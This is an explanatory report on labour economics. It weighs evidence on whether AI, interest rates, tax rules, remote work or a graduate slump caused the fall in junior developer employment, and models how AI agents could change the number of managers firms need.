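The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, argues that higher rates explain the fall in junior employment better than AI does. Job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. Employment reacts later than adverts, because a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

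They also doubt that firms could have replaced juniors with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release the interface that companies needed to build its models into their own systems until that March, and it launched a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for businesses in August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

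Exposed jobs may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that borrowing costs and economic uncertainty affect these sectors most. Adverts for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason. A general hiring freeze in these jobs would then shrink the youngest group most, as people age out of it. (Google sells AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI isn't destroying jobs.)

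Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in claims for unemployment benefit. For each month from January 2015 to October 2025, they estimated the risk that workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups were claiming benefits. In the more exposed groups, such as computing and office work, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. AI exposure appeared to have a large effect after the release when the researchers left interest rates out of their model, but that effect disappeared when they allowed rates to affect exposed groups differently from others.

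New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. Recent graduates were also falling behind in well-paid jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, which suggests a broad slump in graduate hiring.

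This evidence makes ChatGPT's release a poor starting date for measuring AI's effect, but it is less informative about what happened afterwards. Interest rates stayed high while AI spread, so the effects of the two are hard to separate using a single national interest rate. Benefit claims are also a poor measure of a change that came mainly through people not being hired. In a few states, including California and Washington, where much of the software industry is, the risk for computing workers rose after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

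Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation on their payroll data, using other economists' estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to rate changes. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity changed the figure to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

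The sensitivity estimates behind this test come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish between age groups, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected young developers. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses a different method and suggests a larger role for interest rates. Employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the decline relative to other industries.

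The payroll researchers have conceded part of the critics' case about timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (February 2026) reported that once they removed changes affecting a whole firm, the fall among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI.

AI could still explain the 2023 fall if firms cut hiring in anticipation of its effects, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this idea. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities concluded that it could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, yet they did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

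### Over-hiring and the research tax rule

Adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 after two years of heavy hiring. If over-hiring alone explained the later fall in junior employment, it should have returned to its old level and settled there. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI, going back to 2018. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, the most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed. It has since lost about 30 points. The earlier gain was gone by about November 2022, and the most exposed group is now about 17 points below its old relative position.

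That is evidence against a simple correction across all exposed jobs. It is a poor test for developers, though, because the mid-2020 peak came before the technology hiring boom. The peak probably reflects lockdowns, which did more damage to jobs that people couldn't do from home.

An overstaffed firm might hire almost nobody for a few years, which would temporarily push junior employment below normal. But the gap was still widening in June 2026, when the boom's recruits had already left the youngest group because everyone who was 22 or older in 2021 had turned 26.

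The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms. A slump in technology therefore can't explain why young people lost ground in other exposed jobs. But removing developers from the data can't show why firms hired fewer of them. The economists attribute the steep fall among young developers to various factors.

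The same limitation applies to the tax rule. US firms used to deduct developers' pay from their taxable income in the year they paid it. From 2022, section 174 of the tax code made them spread the cost of domestic research, including software development, over five years, starting halfway through the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and would owe $189,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

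The rule raised the cost of developers of every age, yet employment of older developers grew. Firms short of cash might still have cut juniors first, since beginners take longest to earn back what they cost. If so, junior hiring should have started to recover after the rule's reversal, but the shortfall of young workers across all exposed occupations kept growing. A year may be too short for firms to rebuild their junior ranks, however. Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on jobs.

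### Remote work and offshoring

Juniors learn from the people around them, so firms may avoid hiring them into teams that rarely meet in person. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that this effect of remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young US graduates. The rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. Almost all of the lasting rise was in occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In occupations that need people on site, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates' position relative to older graduates worsened in 2020 but soon recovered.

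The economists also had data from a Fortune 500 company. People there who sat near their teammates got more feedback, and the youngest lost the most when they were apart. While its offices were shut, the company hired fewer beginners and more experienced people. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except on teams spread over several sites. A general slump would not explain that exception.

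Remote work could explain why the fall was concentrated among young people and in office jobs, but it does not fit the timing. Remote work jumped in 2020, and the employment gap was still growing in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for how often employers offer remote work reduces the payroll gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Employment of young people was also weaker in AI-exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist.

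Using online profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could on payroll records and still found a link with AI. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

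A firm whose staff work remotely can also hire its juniors in a country with lower wages. The decline among tellers and receptionists suggests that offshoring isn't the whole explanation, because nobody can do those jobs from abroad. Junior developers are much easier to replace this way, since their tasks are well defined and they can deliver their work online. US payroll records would show the loss of a junior job in Seattle but not a replacement hired in Bangalore, so offshoring remains largely untested as an explanation for the fall in junior developer hiring.

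### More graduates and a general slowdown

A surge in computing graduates would make it harder for each of them to find work and should hold down starting pay, but it would not reduce the number of young developers with jobs. That number fell by about a fifth, and for a time young developers' base pay grew slightly faster than older developers' pay. Extra graduates may have made first jobs harder to find, but something else must have caused the fall in employment.

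Slow hiring hurts newcomers most because they have no job to keep. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, blames young people's difficulties on the "low hire, low fire" labour market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* cites rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees as a sign that AI isn't the main cause. But a general slowdown should also have reduced young people's employment in occupations less exposed to AI, where it instead grew by about 10%.

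In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They applied today's exposure scores to official employment records from 21 states, going back to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. The table converts their results to percentages. The last row shows how much worse young workers did in exposed industries than in others, after subtracting the same difference for older workers.

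| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative loss of the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

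The relative loss was about as large in both recessions, long before generative AI, so the loss alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries in the same broad sector, they got a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. The pattern might reflect something else the exposed sectors have in common.

The recent episode looks less like an ordinary downturn. In both recessions, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas recently their employment was stable or slightly up. Outside recessions, the relative change from 2004 to 2019 was nearly always between −8% and +9%, but young workers have now suffered a loss typical of a recession even though total employment was growing.

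### Education as a rival cause or a channel

Education is the only factor that greatly reduces the payroll gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with different adjustments:

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
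| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. The range includes both no gap and the full 18 points.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduate jobs lost young workers. Suppose the pandemic disrupted teaching and employers found recent graduates poorly prepared. Graduate jobs would then have lost young workers even without AI. Since these jobs are also the most exposed to AI, the unadjusted comparison would make AI look responsible for those losses. Education would be a confounder (something linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome), and the smaller, adjusted estimate would be better.

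But AI may affect graduate jobs because it can do what universities teach. If so, adjusting for education would remove some of the effect the economists want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

More data of the same kind may not settle whether AI caused the fall, because few occupations allow a fair comparison. In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, none has more than 35% graduates, so software developers have no unexposed equivalent. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell and exposure made little difference. Where under 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. Disrupted university teaching can't easily explain that gap, because few graduates do these jobs. Most developers have degrees, so the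 result for occupations with mostly graduates is more relevant to them. It suggests that a wider slump in graduate hiring caused part of the fall in their employment.

### Evidence from other countries

Sweden allows a cleaner test of timing, because its central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, analysed 4.6 million job adverts. After the rate rise, adverts in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to the others. After ChatGPT's release, they fell by another 6%, though this further fall could be due to chance. The split depends on how researchers measure exposure. With the scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release.

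The results for employment differed from those for job adverts. Lodefalk and colleagues used monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same employer. By early 2025, employment in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed jobs, had fallen by 5.5% at ages 22 to 25 and 4.9% at ages 26 to 30, and had risen by 1.3% among workers over 50. Most of the fall among the young came in 2024 and 2025, when AI was more capable and interest rates had already had much of their effect. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs had been rising in relative terms before 2022, so the fall doesn't continue an older trend, though the earlier rise makes the estimate less certain.

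Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, so any cuts could fall mainly on the young. But Lodefalk and colleagues found that the change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the fall in hiring. Similarly, in French data on permanent contracts, Palladino and colleagues, whom Meng and Chen cite, found fewer hires and fewer terminations among young workers in highly exposed jobs. US employers can dismiss people far more easily, yet they too adjusted by hiring less, so dismissal rules are unlikely to explain the pattern.

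The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark, where employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations also fell. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested whether the firms using AI were responsible. It linked official employment records to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations that included software development. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces, even when they also provided training and a company chatbot. Across all ages, the study rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%.

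Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced the hiring of junior engineers. The Danish result most likely differs because it concerns chatbots, which may only help staff to write and search faster, while a coding assistant does part of a junior engineer's main task. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before agents could do most routine coding. Rigid employment rules don't explain the difference, since Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

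Finland and Sweden are neighbours with different results, which adds to the doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the main US analyses on data for the whole Finnish population and found no systematic loss of young workers' jobs linked to AI. Differences in method don't seem to explain the contrast with Sweden, where Lodefalk and colleagues found a decline. That decline barely changed when they reweighted their data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's preferred measure of AI exposure.

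*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) found small declines among young workers in Norway that could be due to chance. When Facius and Iacono repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released earlier, the estimated effects became larger for most age groups, so older trends must explain part of the decline. Norway had the highest use of generative AI in Europe in 2025, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, so heavy use alone evidently doesn't cut junior jobs. But the Norwegian data end in March 2025, which is too early to show the effect of capable agents.

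### How much of the fall AI explains

Employment of young US developers fell by about 20% up to mid-2025, and close to half of that fall seems to have happened by June 2023, before AI could do much of their work. Unless firms were cutting jobs in anticipation of AI, it caused at most roughly half of the fall, or ten points. The true figure is probably lower, because high interest rates, the tax rule and remote work continued to affect hiring after June 2023. It is unlikely to be zero, because junior hiring dropped after Copilot arrived at firms whose contracts happened to come up for review. For young workers in all exposed occupations, the payroll estimates of 8 to 18 points are also better read as upper limits on AI's effect, because they include whatever part of the gap other causes explain.

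AI's share has probably grown since mid-2025. The gap has kept widening even though interest rates have fallen and Congress has reversed the tax rule, and agents now write most of the code at some firms. In the official US household survey, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of only 2% among young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. This is only weak evidence that AI's share has grown, because the later estimate shrinks to about 2% when each combination of occupation, state and month counts equally.

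Records that link each firm's use of agents to its hiring by age and occupation would narrow the range most, especially if the timing of adoption depended on something unrelated to hiring plans, such as a contract date. The records would need to include hiring abroad, to show whether firms had replaced juniors with agents or with cheaper juniors elsewhere. Danish, Finnish and Norwegian data for 2026 would show whether agents are having an effect in countries where chatbots had no clear effect. The tax reversal offers another test. If the old rule held back junior hiring, that hiring should now be recovering faster at firms that do a lot of domestic software research than at those that do little.

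## How agents change the number of managers a firm needs

AI agents can reduce the number of managers a firm needs by reducing the number of engineers it employs, or by letting each manager supervise more of them. How many people one manager can supervise depends on which parts of the manager's job agents take over.

### What an engineering manager does

A manager's job consists mainly of six kinds of work, and agents can help with all of them to some extent. The split below is approximate and will shift as agents improve.

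| Task | What agents can do | What still needs a person with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Divide a project into tasks and suggest who should do each | Decide which project gets an engineer whom two teams want |
| Passing information up and down | Collect progress from code and issue trackers, and write reports | Decide what to promise, and deliver bad news |
| Solving problems juniors can't | Explain code, find faults and propose fixes | Choose between designs that would be costly to reverse |
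| Judging performance | Gather evidence from a year's work | Decide on pay, promotion or dismissal |
| Coaching | Answer technical questions and comment on code | Give someone a harder project and accept the risk |
| Settling disputes | Set out each side's case | Make a ruling that both sides have to follow |

Passing on information is probably the most exposed of these tasks to automation. *Skill Deprioritization* (2026) argues that generative AI can replace people who retrieve, analyse and convey information, and that firms will therefore seek these skills less often.

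The right-hand column is mostly decisions that someone has to answer for. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as machines lower the cost of carrying out work, checking it and taking responsibility for it become scarce. They expect firms to have people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check the result and answer for it. An agent might recommend whom to promote, but a firm can't hold it accountable for a bad choice.

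If agents take over half of the work that each direct report creates for a manager, the manager can handle twice as many reports. If they take over a quarter, the manager can handle only a third more.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a firm has *N* engineers and every manager has *s* direct reports. It needs *N*/*s* first-line managers, then *N*/*s*² managers above them, and so on up to one person at the top. The total is

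(*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1).

With 4,096 engineers, a span of 8 gives four layers of management and a span of 16 gives three:

| Managers | Span of 8 | Span of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| First line | 512 | 256 |
| Second layer | 64 | 16 |
| Third layer | 8 | 1 |
| Fourth layer | 1 | none |
| Total | 585 | 273 |

Doubling the span of control removes 312 managers, or 53%. Most of them are first-line managers, but the layers above shrink from 73 people to 17, a fall of 77%. Wider spans therefore eliminate a larger share of director and senior manager posts than of team manager posts.

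Each further doubling of the span removes fewer managers. A span of 32 would remove only about 140 more, and would be wider than any span Google reported in 2017. Real firms also don't fit the formula exactly, because teams differ in size and some managers run a single small product.

### Garicano's theory

The formula takes the span as given. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a theory of what determines it, and *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys that theory and later work. Solving problems takes knowledge, and the people who have it have limited time. Training everyone to solve everything would be very expensive, so firms have less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the rest up to managers, whose role is to solve them.

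Suppose each engineer meets ten problems a week and solves eight alone. A manager spends two hours on each of the other two, so each engineer needs four hours of the manager's time a week. A manager with 32 hours a week for this work can support eight engineers.

AI could help engineers solve nine out of ten problems without their manager. Each engineer would then need two hours of help, and the manager could support 16 engineers. The manager could also support 16 if AI instead helped them answer each question in one hour rather than two.

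Engineers who can solve more problems themselves depend less on managers. But if helping engineers takes managers less time, the firm can save on pay by hiring engineers who know less and ask more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue that better communication technology has had this effect, letting top experts direct many people who know little.

The extra questions can cancel the gain. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple version of the theory in which the most profitable level of workers' knowledge is proportional to the time a consultation takes. In the example, halving that time would lead the firm to hire engineers who solve only four problems out of ten. Each would bring the manager six questions at an hour apiece, so the manager could support five engineers instead of eight. Halving the consultation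 time narrows the manager's span only if the engineers could solve more than two-thirds of their problems to begin with. Otherwise the span widens.

Some evidence from before generative AI supports the theory. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of US law firms in which more knowledgeable partners led larger teams. They also cite French data showing that when a firm grows, pay at each level changes differently depending on whether the firm adds a layer of management.

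The theory fits software imperfectly because the person who solves hard problems may be a technical lead rather than the manager. It may be more useful for estimating how many technical leads a firm needs than how many people managers. It also leaves out disputes and pay.

### A limit set by human decisions

Economists have recently added AI to theories of this kind. Their results come from models, not measurements of firms, so they depend on the models' assumptions.

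Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that each report takes up a fixed share of a manager's time. Part of that share is routine, and AI can shrink it towards zero. The rest goes on decisions that need a person. If *c*₀ is the share of time per report before AI, *f* the part that needs a person, and *a* the factor by which AI divides the routine part, then each report takes

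*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/*a*

of the manager's time, and the span is 1/*c*. However good AI becomes, the span can't exceed 1/*f*.

Suppose a manager starts with eight direct reports and spends an eighth of the working week on each. For each report, decisions that need a person take up a twentieth of the manager's total time.

| Routine work left | Span if some decisions need a person | Span if none do |
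|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 11.4 | 16 |
| A quarter | 14.5 | 32 |
| A tenth | 17.4 | 80 |
| None | 20 | Unlimited |

A firm with 4,096 engineers would still need about 216 managers after AI had taken over all the routine work. If no decisions needed a person, the number of managers would keep falling towards one, the person at the top.

Farach is referring to decisions made when work could go in very different directions and nobody can easily try the alternatives first. Agents may make some of these decisions routine. A team that can't choose between two designs can have agents build both and compare them. Nobody can try out a dismissal this way, so decisions about people are more likely to set the limit than many technical ones.

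In the model, annual appraisals limit a manager's span because each additional direct report adds one. A duty that takes the same time however many people a manager has, such as a monthly budget meeting, doesn't by itself limit the span.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumed the values of *f* rather than measuring them. The paper cites a benchmark in which AI models chose the better path at turning points in software and research projects. They were right 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% when it would emerge only after much more work. This suggests that some decisions are hard for AI. But the benchmark did not test managers, so it can't show how much of their time such decisions take.

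### A span that falls before it rises

Xu and colleagues model a firm with two layers, juniors and experts, where the experts represent middle managers who handle exceptions and check quality. They assume that problems range evenly from easy to hard and that experts can solve all of them. When the firm uses AI to automate junior work, the AI does the easiest tasks and gets some wrong. Juniors have to check all its output, so they must know enough to do those tasks themselves.

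Xu and colleagues conclude that automation first reduces the number of juniors per expert and later increases it. At first, AI removes easy work that juniors did alone, while most of the hard problems still go to experts. Later, the firm employs so few juniors that it can afford to hire much more knowledgeable ones. These juniors refer fewer problems to experts, so the need for experts drops quickly.

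The next table shows this calculation for a firm that starts with 100 juniors, assuming an AI error rate of 10%. It uses the times from one of Xu and colleagues' charts, where checking a task takes 40% as long as doing it and redoing a wrong one takes 80% as long.

| Tasks done by AI | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert | Problems a junior must be able to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3.37 | 41% |
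| 20% | 90 | 27 | 3.28 | 45% |
| 40% | 79 | 24 | 3.25 | 51% |
| 60% | 69 | 20 | 3.44 | 60% |
| 80% | 58 | 10 | 5.84 | 80% |

The span, or number of juniors per expert, falls by less than 4% here at first, then rises substantially. The number of experts falls throughout, though at first more slowly than the number of juniors. If AI becomes reliable and capable enough, the model ends with no experts, only workers who can solve every problem themselves.

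Xu and colleagues also examine AI that helps juniors without replacing any of their tasks. Firms then hire less knowledgeable juniors, who at first take more problems to experts, so the span of control again falls before it rises. If AI answers juniors' questions in place of an expert, the span drops suddenly when the firm adopts it and widens as the AI improves, and the firm again requires less knowledge of its juniors. The same tool can therefore raise or lower the knowledge juniors need to be hired, depending on how the firm uses it.

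The assumption that people check all of AI's work no longer holds everywhere. Many pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied had no human review. With less checking, the firm would need fewer juniors than the table suggests and could hire juniors who know less than the AI does. The assumption that experts can solve every problem matters less, because Xu and colleagues got similar results after relaxing it.

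### The cheapest way to do each task

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) argue in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that a firm should give each task, at every level, to whichever person or AI agent costs least, including the expected cost of mistakes. A person's cost depends on skill and position in the hierarchy. An AI agent's cost includes running it and building it, with the building cost spread over the number of times the firm uses it.

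Suppose a manager spends $200 worth of time on each progress report and has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs the firm $5,000. The expected cost is $250 per report. An agent costs $50,000 to set up and $5 per report to run, and makes such a mistake 2% of the time. If the firm needs 1,000 reports, each costs $50 for setup, $5 to run and $100 in expected mistakes, or $155 in total, so the firm should use the agent. A firm that needs only 100 reports would pay $605 for each and should keep the manager on the task. If the larger firm instead had 1,000 decisions to make, each with a possible mistake costing $50,000, and the other figures stayed the same, a decision would cost $700 with the manager and $1,055 with the agent. Large firms would therefore automate reporting first and keep people for decisions where mistakes are expensive.

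The model assumes that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the cost of more skilled people, and that the cost of coordinating across layers rises no faster for AI than for people. Even then, it predicts a flatter firm only if removing a layer from any hierarchy deeper than the one the firm would choose without AI does not raise costs, a condition that comes close to assuming the result.

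Middle managers are the most exposed only in some versions of Banerjee and colleagues' model. That could happen, for instance, if replacing people higher up the firm saves more money but is harder, so that the middle offers the best balance of savings and ease. The model leaves out how workers refer problems upwards and who is accountable for decisions, which are the two main reasons for having managers in the other models. It is therefore more useful for thinking about individual tasks than about how many managers a firm will keep.

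### Evidence from Copilot users

Some direct evidence that AI reduces coordination comes from open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Maintainers of popular projects are often unpaid, and they have to answer requests, review other people's code and write their own. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied how these maintainers worked with GitHub's Copilot, which then only suggested code as someone typed. One of the researchers worked for GitHub and another for its owner, Microsoft.

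In June 2022 GitHub began giving Copilot free to maintainers of projects that ranked high enough on a secret list. Researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing developers just above the cut-off with those just below it. Nobody outside GitHub knew the ranking formula, so developers couldn't try to get above the cut-off, and the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The full data covered 187,489 developers and two years of activity.

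Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of developers' recorded actions, from about 44%, while project management fell by 10 points, from about 40%. Coding included saving changes and starting new projects. Project management covered discussing and assigning issues, planning, and reviewing other people's changes. These shares don't measure working hours.

Hoffmann and colleagues had expected more coding, but their theory left open whether project management would rise or fall, because easier coding can also create more work to coordinate.

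Developers with free access to Copilot also asked for fewer code reviews and assigned fewer issues to others. Their projects had about 17 fewer collaborators, from a starting point of 22, partly because they moved to smaller projects. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that they were less likely to seek help from other developers and used Copilot instead. The changes were larger for less experienced developers, whose questions would otherwise take up the most of other people's time.

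The size of these effects is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 points, yet project management's share of developers' work fell by 10 points on average among all eligible developers. If only the extra users had changed their behaviour, their share would have had to fall by more than 160 points, which is impossible. The study may have missed a lot of Copilot use, since it didn't count licences bought by employers. Colleagues with free access may also have affected maintainers on the same project. Or the two groups may have differed in some way unrelated to Copilot. The direction of the shift is better supported, because it also appeared when the researchers matched similar developers and when they compared changes over time.

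The effects also weakened after the first year. Maintainers differ from engineering managers because they don't set anyone's pay and many of their collaborators are strangers. Similar results for developers who used a company email address suggest that the shift happens in paid work too, but not that firms can do without managers. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles*, Hoffmann nevertheless predicts flatter hierarchies and less need for "so many middle management tasks".

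Agents may increase coordination work, whereas Copilot, which only completes code, removed some questions between developers. Agents produce so much code that people have more to check and agree on. At Anthropic, meeting time rose even among technical staff who manage nobody. Reviewers' workload also grew at the company He and colleagues studied, and Hoffmann and colleagues count review as project management.

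If engineers take their questions to an AI tool, their manager may have more free time but find out about problems later. A manager often learns that a project is in trouble, or that a junior is struggling, because someone asks for help. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, told Eastwood in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that he was concerned about a "retreat away from teamwork".

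### Fewer juniors to manage

Under the layer formula, the number of managers falls almost in proportion to the number of engineers. If the firm with 4,096 engineers shrank to 2,048 and kept a span of 8, it would need 293 managers instead of 585, even if agents did none of the managers' work.

Losing juniors should reduce the need for managers more than losing the same number of seniors, because juniors need more help. Suppose a junior takes five hours of a manager's week, a senior takes three, and a manager has 30 hours a week for direct reports. A firm with 60 juniors and 40 seniors needs 14 managers, ten for the juniors and four for the seniors. If it stops replacing juniors who leave until 30 are left, it will have 30% fewer engineers and need 36% fewer managers.

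Smaller teams, by contrast, increase the number of managers a firm needs. If agents let a firm reorganise 100 engineers from ten teams of ten into twenty teams of five, and every team has its own manager, the number of managers doubles. The firm can avoid this by giving each manager two teams, but each manager then has to follow two projects and deal with two sets of customers.

Hard problems remain even when a firm no longer employs the juniors who used to bring them to someone more senior. In Xu and colleagues' model, a firm that automates easy tasks still has most of the difficult ones. Xu and colleagues warn that removing management layers too early could leave too few people to handle exceptions and check quality. Technical leads' jobs are therefore probably safer than those of managers who mainly assign work to juniors and report on it.

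Some of a manager's work may also move to the engineers who direct agents. Farach points out that each agent may take up some of its supervisor's attention, just as each person does. A firm could then employ fewer managers without reducing the total time its staff spend managing.

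## What has happened to middle managers so far

Large technology firms began cutting managers in late 2022, well before agents could do much of a manager's work. Agents may have added to the cuts since then, but the evidence is far weaker than it is for juniors. Studies of young developers use payroll records for millions of workers, while evidence on managers comes mostly from company statements, job adverts and opinion surveys.

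General layoffs also remove managers, but they don't make a firm flatter. If a firm with 800 engineers and 100 managers lays off a fifth of each group, each remaining manager still has eight direct reports. If it removes only 20 managers, each remaining manager has ten.

### Flattening before agents

According to the publisher O'Reilly, technology firms added layers of management during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and the layoffs that followed hit managers disproportionately. Meta has been removing layers of management since 2023, its "year of efficiency". Axios reported that Google cut vice-president and manager roles by 10% in 2024. When Microsoft laid off thousands of people in 2025, it said one goal was to have fewer layers, though it also dismissed staff who weren't managers.

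In a September 2024 memo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each part of the company to raise the number of workers per manager by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He wrote that fast growth had added managers and layers, so that staff now held "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". The memo mentions generative AI only as something Amazon was investing in.

A firm can meet such a target without dismissing anyone. Suppose a division has 700 workers and 100 managers, or seven workers for each manager. It could raise the ratio to about eight by dismissing 13 managers, by moving 12 managers into non-managerial jobs, or by hiring another 105 workers. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company wanted fewer layers but not necessarily fewer managers, and might enlarge teams or give managers other roles. Amazon reportedly met the target on time,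 but one can't infer from this how many managers it dismissed.

Among 8,500 small businesses in Gusto's payroll data, the number of workers per manager also rose, from just over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. Restaurants and other service businesses started the trend because they needed to save money as wages and interest rates rose, so agents can't have been the original cause.

Ordinary software also reduced the need for managers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examined firms that adopted tools for organising shared work. These firms hired fewer managers per non-manager than other firms and asked new managers for fewer skills. Their adverts for non-managers used 5–7% more words about working in a decentralised setting. The study concludes that staff needed less supervision because of the tools. Agents that track progress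 and write reports may continue this trend.

### Amazon's 30,000 job cuts

In summer 2025, Jassy told Amazon's staff that he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" (Fortune, 2025). In October the company announced cuts of about 14,000 corporate jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers and move resources to Amazon's "biggest bets", according to Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025).

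Galetti's letter also called AI the most transformative technology since the internet, and CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* treated this as the reason for the cuts. Two days later, Jassy told investors on a call that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He blamed culture and the layers left by years of fast growth, as Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reported.

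Some teams had not finished reorganising by October, and in January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more job cuts. In its statement, Amazon (2026) again gave layers and bureaucracy as the reasons and did not mention AI. It offered most of the affected US staff 90 days to look for another job at the company, so fewer than 16,000 people may have left. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that Amazon had hired heavily when the pandemic raised demand.

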